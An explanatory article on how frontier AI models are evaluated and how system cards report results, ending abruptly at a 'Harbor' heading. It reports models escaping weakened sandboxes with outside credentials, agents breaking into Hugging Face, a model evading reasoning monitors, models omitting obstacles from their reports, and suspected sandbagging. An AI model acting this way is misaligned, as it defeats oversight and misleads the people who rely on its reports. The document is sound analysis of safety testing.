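# Evaluating frontier AI models: the frameworks and public test suites in use, and how model cards report them

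## What are frontier evaluations and model cards?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A frontier evaluation tests such a model using a set of tasks, specified conditions for attempting them, and a rule for scoring the outcome. Developers have to measure a model's abilities because these come from training and can't be determined by reading its code. Customers use the scores to choose between models, and developers use some of them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Developers publish part of the evidence in a model card, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card.

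### From task to score

CVE Rediscovery, which Anthropic built for its own use, shows the basic parts of an evaluation. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The model receives software from before a known vulnerability was fixed and has to find that vulnerability. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 vulnerabilities in the set, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The previous version, Mythos 5.1, found 78.3%, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026).

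Anthropic defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including the model's reasoning and tool use. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers usually run several trials per task. They commonly report the results as *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over any repeats. For example, a model that gets four trials at each of 100 tasks and succeeds in 240 of the 400 trials has a pass@1 of 60%, even if it solved 80 of the tasks at least once.

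The *grader* decides the score and can be a program, a human or another model. A program can check whether code passes its tests. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, uses the harder criterion of whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept the change. Graders also make mistakes. For example, Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

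FrontierCode is also a *benchmark*, an evaluation with a fixed task set and metric that testers can run on many models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they launched new models in November 2026. An *evaluation suite* is a collection of evaluations that testers run or report together. One example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. Version 5 of the index has nine evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon is one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall but ranks first in only four of the nine.

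Every test runs the model inside a *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory management and limits for that test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, explains that a test of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) evaluates the harness and the model together. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw a newer model score better than expected on a database task. The model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he repaired the defect, much of the apparent gain disappeared.

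Testers also choose the *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much computation the model may use to think before it answers. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at Anthropic's Xhigh setting and 45.3% at High. The High score is close to Opus 5.5's best score of 45.5%, and Anthropic says it came at about half the cost per task.

Effort is one part of *elicitation*, the work a tester does to bring out a model's full ability. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities using high-capability settings, the best tools and prompts available and, where necessary, versions of the model that almost never refuse on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better method. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since it may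 only mean that the tester did not try hard enough.

Saturation and contamination can make high scores hard to interpret. *Saturation* occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key can put the practical maximum, or *noise ceiling*, below 100%. If the key is wrong for one task in twenty, a flawless model scores about 95%. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. Both concerns arose with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 100%. Citing contamination, OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to newer items, but a set of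 20 gives only a coarse measurement.

### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, others what it tends to do when it has the choice, and others how well the safeguards around it work. Similar scores can therefore mean different things. CVE Rediscovery, for example, measures ability. To measure behaviour, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

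Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but broke out far less often, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. The model's behaviour may have really changed. The drop may also reflect *evaluation awareness*, meaning signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on outside tests, study of the model's internal workings and monitoring during training.

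Safeguard tests measure whether someone trying to get past a model's protections can do so. A best-practice document from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, defines such "red-team" testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and excludes it from its guidance on other evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). Fable 5.2 uses classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block penetration testing and most biology research. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, but this figure measures how often the classifiers block requests, not how hard they are to defeat. Anthropic separately claims that the protection is as robust as before.

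Samadi also warns that if a developer publishes only results measured with safeguards in place, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. Readers can also make the reverse error of judging a product by results measured without its safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in one set of agent tests, but Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. This is a poor result for the model, but customers can learn little from it about the product's safety.

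### Three meanings of "framework"

Engineers use "framework" to mean evaluation software that gives a model tasks, runs its tools, scores its output and logs the run. A framework in this sense is broader than a harness, because the same software can run a model with a plain prompt or with web search and a memory file, and those are two different harnesses.

A *safety framework* is a company policy that ties levels of ability to safeguards. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Since the revision described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework has tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two *capability thresholds* in each. A system with High capability could amplify existing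 routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A system with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards in place during its development. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it judged that Opus 5.5 can help with known chemical or biological weapons (the level it calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2).

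No score triggers these thresholds automatically. OpenAI treated one model as High in biology as a precaution, though its *GPT-5 System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Samadi finds that OpenAI's written policy allows holistic judgement of all the evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards, calls Anthropic's assessments of marginal risk "a function of vibes", though he agrees with most of the resulting decisions.

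Researchers also use "framework" to mean a standard for reporting results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that pairs every score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The template does not run tests or trigger safeguards. Such standards are new, and NIST, the US standards institute, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

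### From model card to system card

Model cards were originally meant to address a narrower problem, that a model's average score can hide its failure on one group. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), people had mainly compared machine-learning models by their performance on a whole test set. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later work with colleagues showed that they made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) cite her case in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which argues that every released model should come with a one- to two-page record.

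Their paper, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, suggests nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as demographic groups or lighting conditions, that may change performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The proposal called for separate results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. It based the section on intended use on warning labels for food and toys, and its sample warnings include one against using a model on very short texts. The proposal includes two complete examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

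*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports that model cards became the default documentation on Hugging Face, a large platform for open models, and that Google and Salesforce adopted them. It also finds that both the effort put into such documentation and its quality are lacking.

Model cards are harder to apply to general-purpose models. A short table can describe how well a smile detector does its single task, but a frontier model writes code, answers medical questions and might help an attacker. Dhar and colleagues point out that the original model card guidance does not prescribe how to link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

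The subject of these documents also changed, from a model to the product built around it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request, so a document about one model would have missed much of the product. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a document about the model alone would not show customers which of their requests each product will block. System cards cover these other parts of the product, and they have grown far beyond two pages. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), calls Anthropic's "giant doorstops". The cards still include tests for bias, but the summary of the Opus 5.5 card opens with weapons, automated AI research and misalignment.

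### Launch posts and cards

Developers usually publish a launch post as well as a card for a new model, and reading only one gives a one-sided picture. Most of the capability scores are in the post. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also reports gains of 9 points on a benchmark of scientific work and 6.2 points on GDPval v2, an internal test built from real business projects.

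By contrast, the card for the same release, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High threshold for self-improvement. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also adjusted the new models' refusals after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

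Companies generally follow this division, but there are exceptions on both sides. Model cards include tests of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Samadi describes it, combines capability reporting with safety evidence. Launch posts include selected safety figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model stays within its limits on a hard or impossible task. It based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding a caveat missing from the launch post that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

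### Reading a published score

To interpret any score published in a post or model card, a reader needs to find out who ran the test, what they ran, and under what conditions.

Knowing what a tester ran means knowing the exact model as well as the exact test. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel. OpenAI (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the setting could change the risk. This saves work and is often reasonable, but it means that many of the safety results used for Pro were measured on GPT-5.5.

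Even when the model is the same, a score can fail to reflect how the product behaves because the test conditions differ. Except where noted, the results in OpenAI's cards come from an offline setting, not live use. Its published ExploitBench results for Astra reflect a special access programme, Daybreak Blue, so an ordinary customer would not get the same behaviour. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, it switched off the safeguards on Opus. This is sensible for comparing ability, but the figure would mislead anyone who took it to describe what Opus will do for the public.

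The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much results can vary with the tester. By Mowshowitz's reading of the card, OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight regression from GPT-6 Astra. Of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model recognized a test and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, given the model's signs of evaluation awareness, but different tasks or better elicitation by one of the testers could also explain the disagreement. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

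## What does a current model card contain, and who ran the tests in it?

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The two cards differ in what they put first, how much they report about ordinary ability, and where they present outsiders' findings.

### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI publishes the GPT-6.2 card as a set of linked web pages with a PDF copy. The card opens with a change log, followed by a safety overview, a chapter on data and training, and an account of how OpenAI uses the two models internally. Next comes the preparedness assessment, in which OpenAI judges the models against its capability thresholds. In the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September, this assessment is chapter 10, which begins on page 71, after chapters on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability (how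 reliably a monitor can catch bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions). The new order is better for readers who mainly want to know how dangerous OpenAI thinks the model is.

The GPT-6.2 card also groups tests by their use, so readers can see which scores OpenAI says it relied on. Under biology and chemistry, OpenAI lists one group of evaluations for assessing the High threshold, another for assessing Critical, and a third of "additional informational assessments". OpenAI words the cybersecurity heading more cautiously, describing evaluations "used to inform the assessment of" Critical capabilities.

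In the September card, alignment takes about 23 pages and monitorability about 27, while health and hallucinations share three. The chapter on harmful requests relies on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates are a poor measure of how often the models fail in ordinary use. It also ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the released product.

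A very short chapter covers internal use before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal use that involved tools, and required the model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's cards are much longer. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, has at least 210 pages. After a four-page summary and a short introduction, it gives about 31 pages to evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 14 to cybersecurity, 18 to harmful requests and related safeguards, 13 to the safety of agents, 49 to alignment, 27 to model welfare and 40 to capabilities. The welfare chapter includes how the model describes its own circumstances and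 how often it expresses distress.

The 5.2 card keeps this order, judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's account. It has sections on sandbox escapes, impossible tasks and the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. None of these had its own section in the September card. The new sections probably reflect the year's incidents. Anthropic had already written in September that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about alignment, and it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

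Anthropic explained the reasoning for that change in a separate Risk Report in August 2026. The card only updates that report, so readers need both documents for the full argument on alignment risk.

The two companies' cards are closer in length when only the topics they share are compared. In the September cards, Anthropic spent about 80 pages on harmful requests, agents and alignment, and OpenAI spent about 64 on roughly the same topics, in its chapters from model safety to monitorability. Much of the remaining gap comes from Anthropic's coverage of welfare and capabilities. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's Astra card have no counterpart to either, apart from some health benchmarks. Anthropic's capabilities chapter ranges from software engineering to organic chemistry, with a section for each benchmark or group of benchmarks.

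| Card | Published in 2026 | Order of subjects | Threshold judgements | Outside testers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | overview, training, internal use, harmful requests, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability, preparedness | chapter 10, from page 71 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | opens with overview, training, internal use, preparedness, safeguards | chapter 2 | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research |
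| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | introduction, scaling-policy evaluations, cyber, safeguards, agents, alignment, welfare, capabilities | chapter 2, from page 14 | METR |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | training, scaling-policy evaluations, cyber, safeguards, agents, alignment; also welfare | chapter 2 | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design |

A card with a capabilities chapter has to compare the new model with its rivals, but its developer may not have tested them all. Anthropic says in the September card that it generally takes rival models' scores from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and that it ran the tests itself in some cases. A single row of a table can therefore contain scores from two or three testers. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which refers readers to the card for methods, compares the model with GPT-6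 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks. Neither rival has a score on three of them, including Anthropic's own CVE Rediscovery.

Results within a single card also come from different versions of the model. Anthropic takes snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, results come from the final snapshot, but each section may cover either Mythos, to show the underlying ability, or Fable, to show what the public gets, and Anthropic labels which one it used.

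### One result from test to safeguard

In a biology exercise described in the 5.2 card, sixteen participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another sixteen on a scenario about rare earths. Graders rated the teams' reports. A team of phage experts produced the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

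To compare the model with earlier ones, the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the teams used the full 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the estimate implies that the model made them about seven and a half times as fast. The same calculation gives about four times for Opus 5.5.

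I would not rely much on those multiples, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card give reasons to think they could be too high or too low.

The graders' figure is an estimate, and the participants could only guess how they would have done alone. The reports depend on the people in the team as well as on the model. But the teams had significant operational trouble with the tools around the model, so a smoother set-up might have produced better reports.

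Anthropic then had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches it by functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic decided that the model had not, and the exercise gave a fairly direct reason. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" of a kind an expert is supposed to avoid, such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is a fair complaint, because the estimate of working days nearly doubled and Anthropic's decision stayed the same.

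Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers instead. Customers who use the model through Anthropic's API must set up this fallback themselves. Life-science organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions. The exercise did not create any of these measures, but a CB-2 finding could have led to stricter ones.

A model can also score in the range for a threshold without being judged to have reached it. In the September card, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was tested on running influence campaigns, and it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but whether the model meets the threshold remains unknown.

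OpenAI reached the opposite judgement on self-improvement. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reported that none of the three models reached the High threshold. For GPT-6.2, it placed Astra above the threshold and Sol below it. It used five tests, which Mowshowitz considers too few for a great picture but good enough alongside experience from internal use. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of internal training and evaluation, though it presents these as measures for both models and for other risks too.

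The company makes these decisions internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### How outside testers enter a card

Anthropic states in the September card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. It also engages outside evaluators, who test versions of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, versions without that training, or both. An outside result may therefore describe a version that no customer will use. The outside evaluators' findings contribute to Anthropic's risk judgements and to its decision to launch.

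The main testers in the four cards have different specialities:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra for alignment and monitorability and GPT-6.2 Astra for cyber abilities. Its work on Mythos 5.2 appears in the alignment chapter.
- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, contributed to Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research.
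- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested the alignment of GPT-6 Astra.
- SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra on biology.
- Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on cyber tasks.
- Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems, worked with OpenAI on tests of prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

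Help Net Security also lists Frontier Design among those who tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. It lists no US government body, but CAISI, the US counterpart of the UK institute, may have taken part and been left out of the short news report.

Outside testers get little space. In the Astra card, UK AISI's alignment work takes up about two pages and Apollo's less than one, while OpenAI's own tests of whether the model can evade monitors fill about twelve. Length is a poor measure of influence, and a short section may summarise months of work, but a reader cannot check much of the method from a single page.

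Where a result appears in a model card can matter. In the GPT-6.2 card, the section numbers place Sequitur's and SecureBio's findings under "additional informational assessments", apart from the tests that OpenAI lists for assessing the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated Sequitur's finding of large improvements in biology as background in its judgement. It may still have weighed the finding heavily, since its policy allows it to consider all the evidence.

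Outside testers sometimes reach different conclusions from each other, too. UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber abilities, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both findings can be true, because a model can match its predecessor and still be among the best available.

Outside testers also find things the developer was not looking for. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic gave the incident its own section in the card and rated it low severity. In the summary, Anthropic refers to the tester only as "a partner".

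A model card is the developer's document, so outside findings usually reach the public in a form the developer has approved. If the tester also publishes a separate report, readers can compare the two, and critics can use the report to challenge conclusions the developer has reached in its own favour. METR published one a few days before Mowshowitz's review of the 5.2 card. By his account, it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He uses the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that the model had not triggered one of its autonomy thresholds. In September, Anthropic had cited METR's external testing of Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment of low risk, but that was separate work on a different model, so METR did not contradict itself.

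The alignment chapter of the September card also includes an unusual section, about a page long, titled "Claude's review of this assessment". Claude's observations may be useful, but they can't count as outside review.

### Changes after release

OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month. On 9 September, it added the caveat about reliability and explained which alignment evaluations it had built after training. It also rewrote a section on *metagaming*, the model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI removed a chart there to reduce confusion and added examples of the model's reasoning.

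On 22 September OpenAI revised some of the scores in the card. It had misconfigured its HealthBench evaluations, which test answers to health questions, so it replaced Astra's values in the main text. It had also updated some of the alignment tests since the launch. For these it put a note in the main text and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so the card now contains two sets of alignment results for Astra. The same appendix introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later OpenAI added a further appendix, about dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

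Keeping the old results beside the new ones is the better practice, because readers can see how much the change in the test moved the score. The log gives the reason the HealthBench values changed, but not the old or new figures. Anyone quoting the Astra card should give the date of the version they used.

Copies of a card's text can also become outdated. OpenAI published the opening summary of the Astra card as a separate post, *Safety overview* (2026). In the card, the paragraph on alignment ends with a sentence directing readers to the limitations of the tests, including those caused by evaluation awareness. The post lacks that sentence. OpenAI probably added it to the card during the September revisions without updating the post.

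Anthropic's corrections can be just as relevant to a score. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card in June, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, from maximum to high. Anyone who had copied the original figures would have attributed correct numbers to the wrong model or setting. In the same log, Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with contributing to one of the biology evaluations, a credit missing from the original card.

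Some changes appear in new documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, an addendum of 29 October for an updated GPT-6 Luna, and a full card for GPT-6 Cyber. On 23 November OpenAI also began to offer another version of GPT-6.2, for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. The card from the previous week did not include results for this version. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* quotes the company as saying that it meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The article also reports a slight rise in refusals of legitimate requests in difficult tests.

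In May 2025 OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, where it planned to update results for harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions after a model's launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* also covered complaints that OpenAI, Google and xAI were not taking safety seriously, and noted that some safety reports had come out months after the model or not at all. xAI had just missed its own deadline for a safety report. These complaints are now a year and a half old, so they don't show what the companies do today.

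### Is a longer card better?

OpenAI's model cards contain less than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI publishes most of its capability scores in launch posts. The more serious complaints are about missing explanations. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to show more curiosity about why GPT-6.2 scored worse than its predecessor on some tests, since the company should have some idea of the reason. Without an explanation, readers have to guess whether the model got worse, the test changed or the model deliberately underperformed.

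A shorter card has the advantage that people may actually read it. Even Mowshowitz wrote that he eventually had to skip things in the Fable 5 card. The Astra card's overview makes seven points in about two pages, including the unwelcome finding that the model had become harder to monitor. A customer with ten minutes will learn more from that overview than from a long chapter on test details.

But a long card can include a short summary, as Anthropic's does. Mowshowitz also observes that much of the material in the GPT-6.2 card has to be there in case something goes wrong, even if it looks exactly as expected at the time. An investigator who wants to know a year later what a developer tested will need the routine results. I think this favours the longer form, provided that the developer is honest about the bad news in the summary.

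A long model card can still leave out the most important information, which is what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic's biology section describes the exercise, the participants and the model's mistakes in detail, but Mowshowitz could not tell from it what that result would have been. A sentence stating it in advance would have helped him more than many more pages of results.

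## What software runs the evaluations?

UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, three of the outside testers in this autumn's model cards, use an evaluation framework called Inspect. UK AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

### One task, step by step

An evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each sample in the dataset pairs an input (usually the prompt) with a target (the right answer, or notes for grading). The solver produces the model's answer. It can be a single call to the model or an agent that repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result. The scorer grades the answer by matching text, by asking a model to judge it, or by running custom code.

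A task in which the model runs commands also needs a sandbox. Inspect's standard choice is a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* includes a small example that tests whether a model can use a tool to look for a file. In outline:

```text
task file_probe
  dataset   question: Is bar.txt in this folder?
            target:   Yes
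            files:    bar.txt
  tool      list_files(folder): run "ls" in the sandbox
  solver    offer the model list_files, then get its answer
  sandbox   Docker container
  scorer    correct if the answer contains the target
```

When a tester runs this task, Inspect starts a container and copies bar.txt into it. Inspect then sends the model the question and a description of the tool, and the model should call the tool to list the folder. The tool's code runs on the tester's machine, and only the `ls` command runs inside the container. Inspect returns the listing, the model answers, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains "Yes".

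If a command fails because the model lacks permission, the model receives the error and can try another approach. If the connection to the container drops, Inspect ends the sample with an error, so testers can tell the fault apart from a wrong answer.

The scoring rule in this example gives full marks to a model that guesses "Yes" without looking in the folder, and to one that replies "Yes or no? I can't tell." A tester could catch the guessing by adding a sample without the file. The target would then be "No", but "Not sure" would also pass because it starts with the same two letters. Larger evaluations can have the same problems in forms that are harder to spot, so it helps to have a record of what the model did.

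### What a second party can check in the log

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log records the task, the model, the solver and its settings, the number of tokens used and the overall results, plus each sample's input, output, target and score.

With the log of file_probe, someone who had no part in the test could check several things:

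- whether the model called list_files before it answered, or just guessed
- whether the tool returned the right listing, so that a broken tool doesn't count against the model
- whether a stricter scoring rule would change the result, without running the model again
- whether the result holds up in a new run, using the configuration exported from the log

Anyone comparing scores should check which model did the grading. Inspect's standard scorer for factual answers has the model under test grade its own answers unless the tester names another grader. A comparison of two models with this default therefore uses a different grader for each.

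If a tester changes a score with Inspect's editing function, Inspect keeps the original value, records the editor's name and reason, and recalculates the totals. This helps with honest mistakes but offers less protection against a dishonest tester, who holds the file and can rewrite it without using that function.

Logs can be several gigabytes, so reviewers often need software to read them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Analysis* lists a scanning tool that looks for misconfigured environments, refusals and evaluation awareness. Transluce, an outside organisation, provides a converter that loads Inspect logs into its analysis tool, Docent.

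But readers can run these checks only if the tester shares the log. With only a percentage in a model card, they can't tell whether the model guessed or the tool broke.

### Inspect Evals and its version numbers

Testers can use existing evaluations from the Inspect Evals library, which implements more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks. The library began in 2024 as a set of examples. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's release page *Inspect Evals* (2026, version of 23 November). The selection criteria in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) favour agentic tasks over simple questions and answers, and tests hard enough to distinguish between frontier models.

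Two testers who use the same implementation remove one possible reason for their scores to differ. Implementations change over time, so each task in Inspect Evals has a version such as 3-A. Under the rules in *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new prompt, a different dataset or a fixed scoring bug. The letter changes when users have to call the task differently.

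MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. The maintainers had raised the time limit to six minutes per sample, which may improve a model's work. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives made-up figures in which GPT-5 on version 4 beats GPT-4o on version 3 by 4.6 points. When GPT-4o also runs on version 4, the gap falls to 3.5 points. The standard errors are between 4 and 6 points, so neither gap would be good evidence that GPT-5 is better.

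A tester can fix the mismatch by rerunning the old model on the new version or by installing the old version and testing the new model on it. Either can be expensive when the task involves agents.

Results with the same version number may not be fully comparable, though Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats them as if they are. For example, version 4-B of MLE-Bench lets testers set the processor and memory limits, so two runs of that version can give the agents quite different machines.

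Since 8 May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals have not accepted code for new evaluations. Contributors instead keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The library's *About the Register* explains that evaluations in a single package needed conflicting versions of other software, and that fully reviewing every submission took too much effort. Each evaluation can now keep a stable set-up, but most quality checks inform users without blocking a submission, so a listing is weak evidence that an evaluation works as intended.

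### The older question-and-answer runners

Several well-known frameworks date from a time when a typical test was a list of questions with known answers.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built lm-evaluation-harness, a framework (despite its name) for running many academic benchmarks on any language model with the same code. For a multiple-choice question, it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't need to write anything. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It works best with open models, because companies often withhold these probabilities for their leading products.

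Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) dates from 2022, when developers reported results on different tests, which made their models hard to compare. The Stanford team ran 30 models under standard conditions and measured more than accuracy. For example, they checked whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, and whether small changes to a question caused mistakes.

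OpenAI released Evals with GPT-4 in March 2023. Evals combined a framework with a public registry to which outsiders could contribute tests. In 2024 the company added simple-evals, a much smaller library that showed how OpenAI had obtained its published benchmark scores. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop updating simple-evals for new models and results, but would keep it as a reference for the benchmarks HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA.

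EleutherAI and Stanford were still updating their frameworks in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether they maintain them in late 2026. The current status of OpenAI Evals is also unconfirmed.

### Harbor

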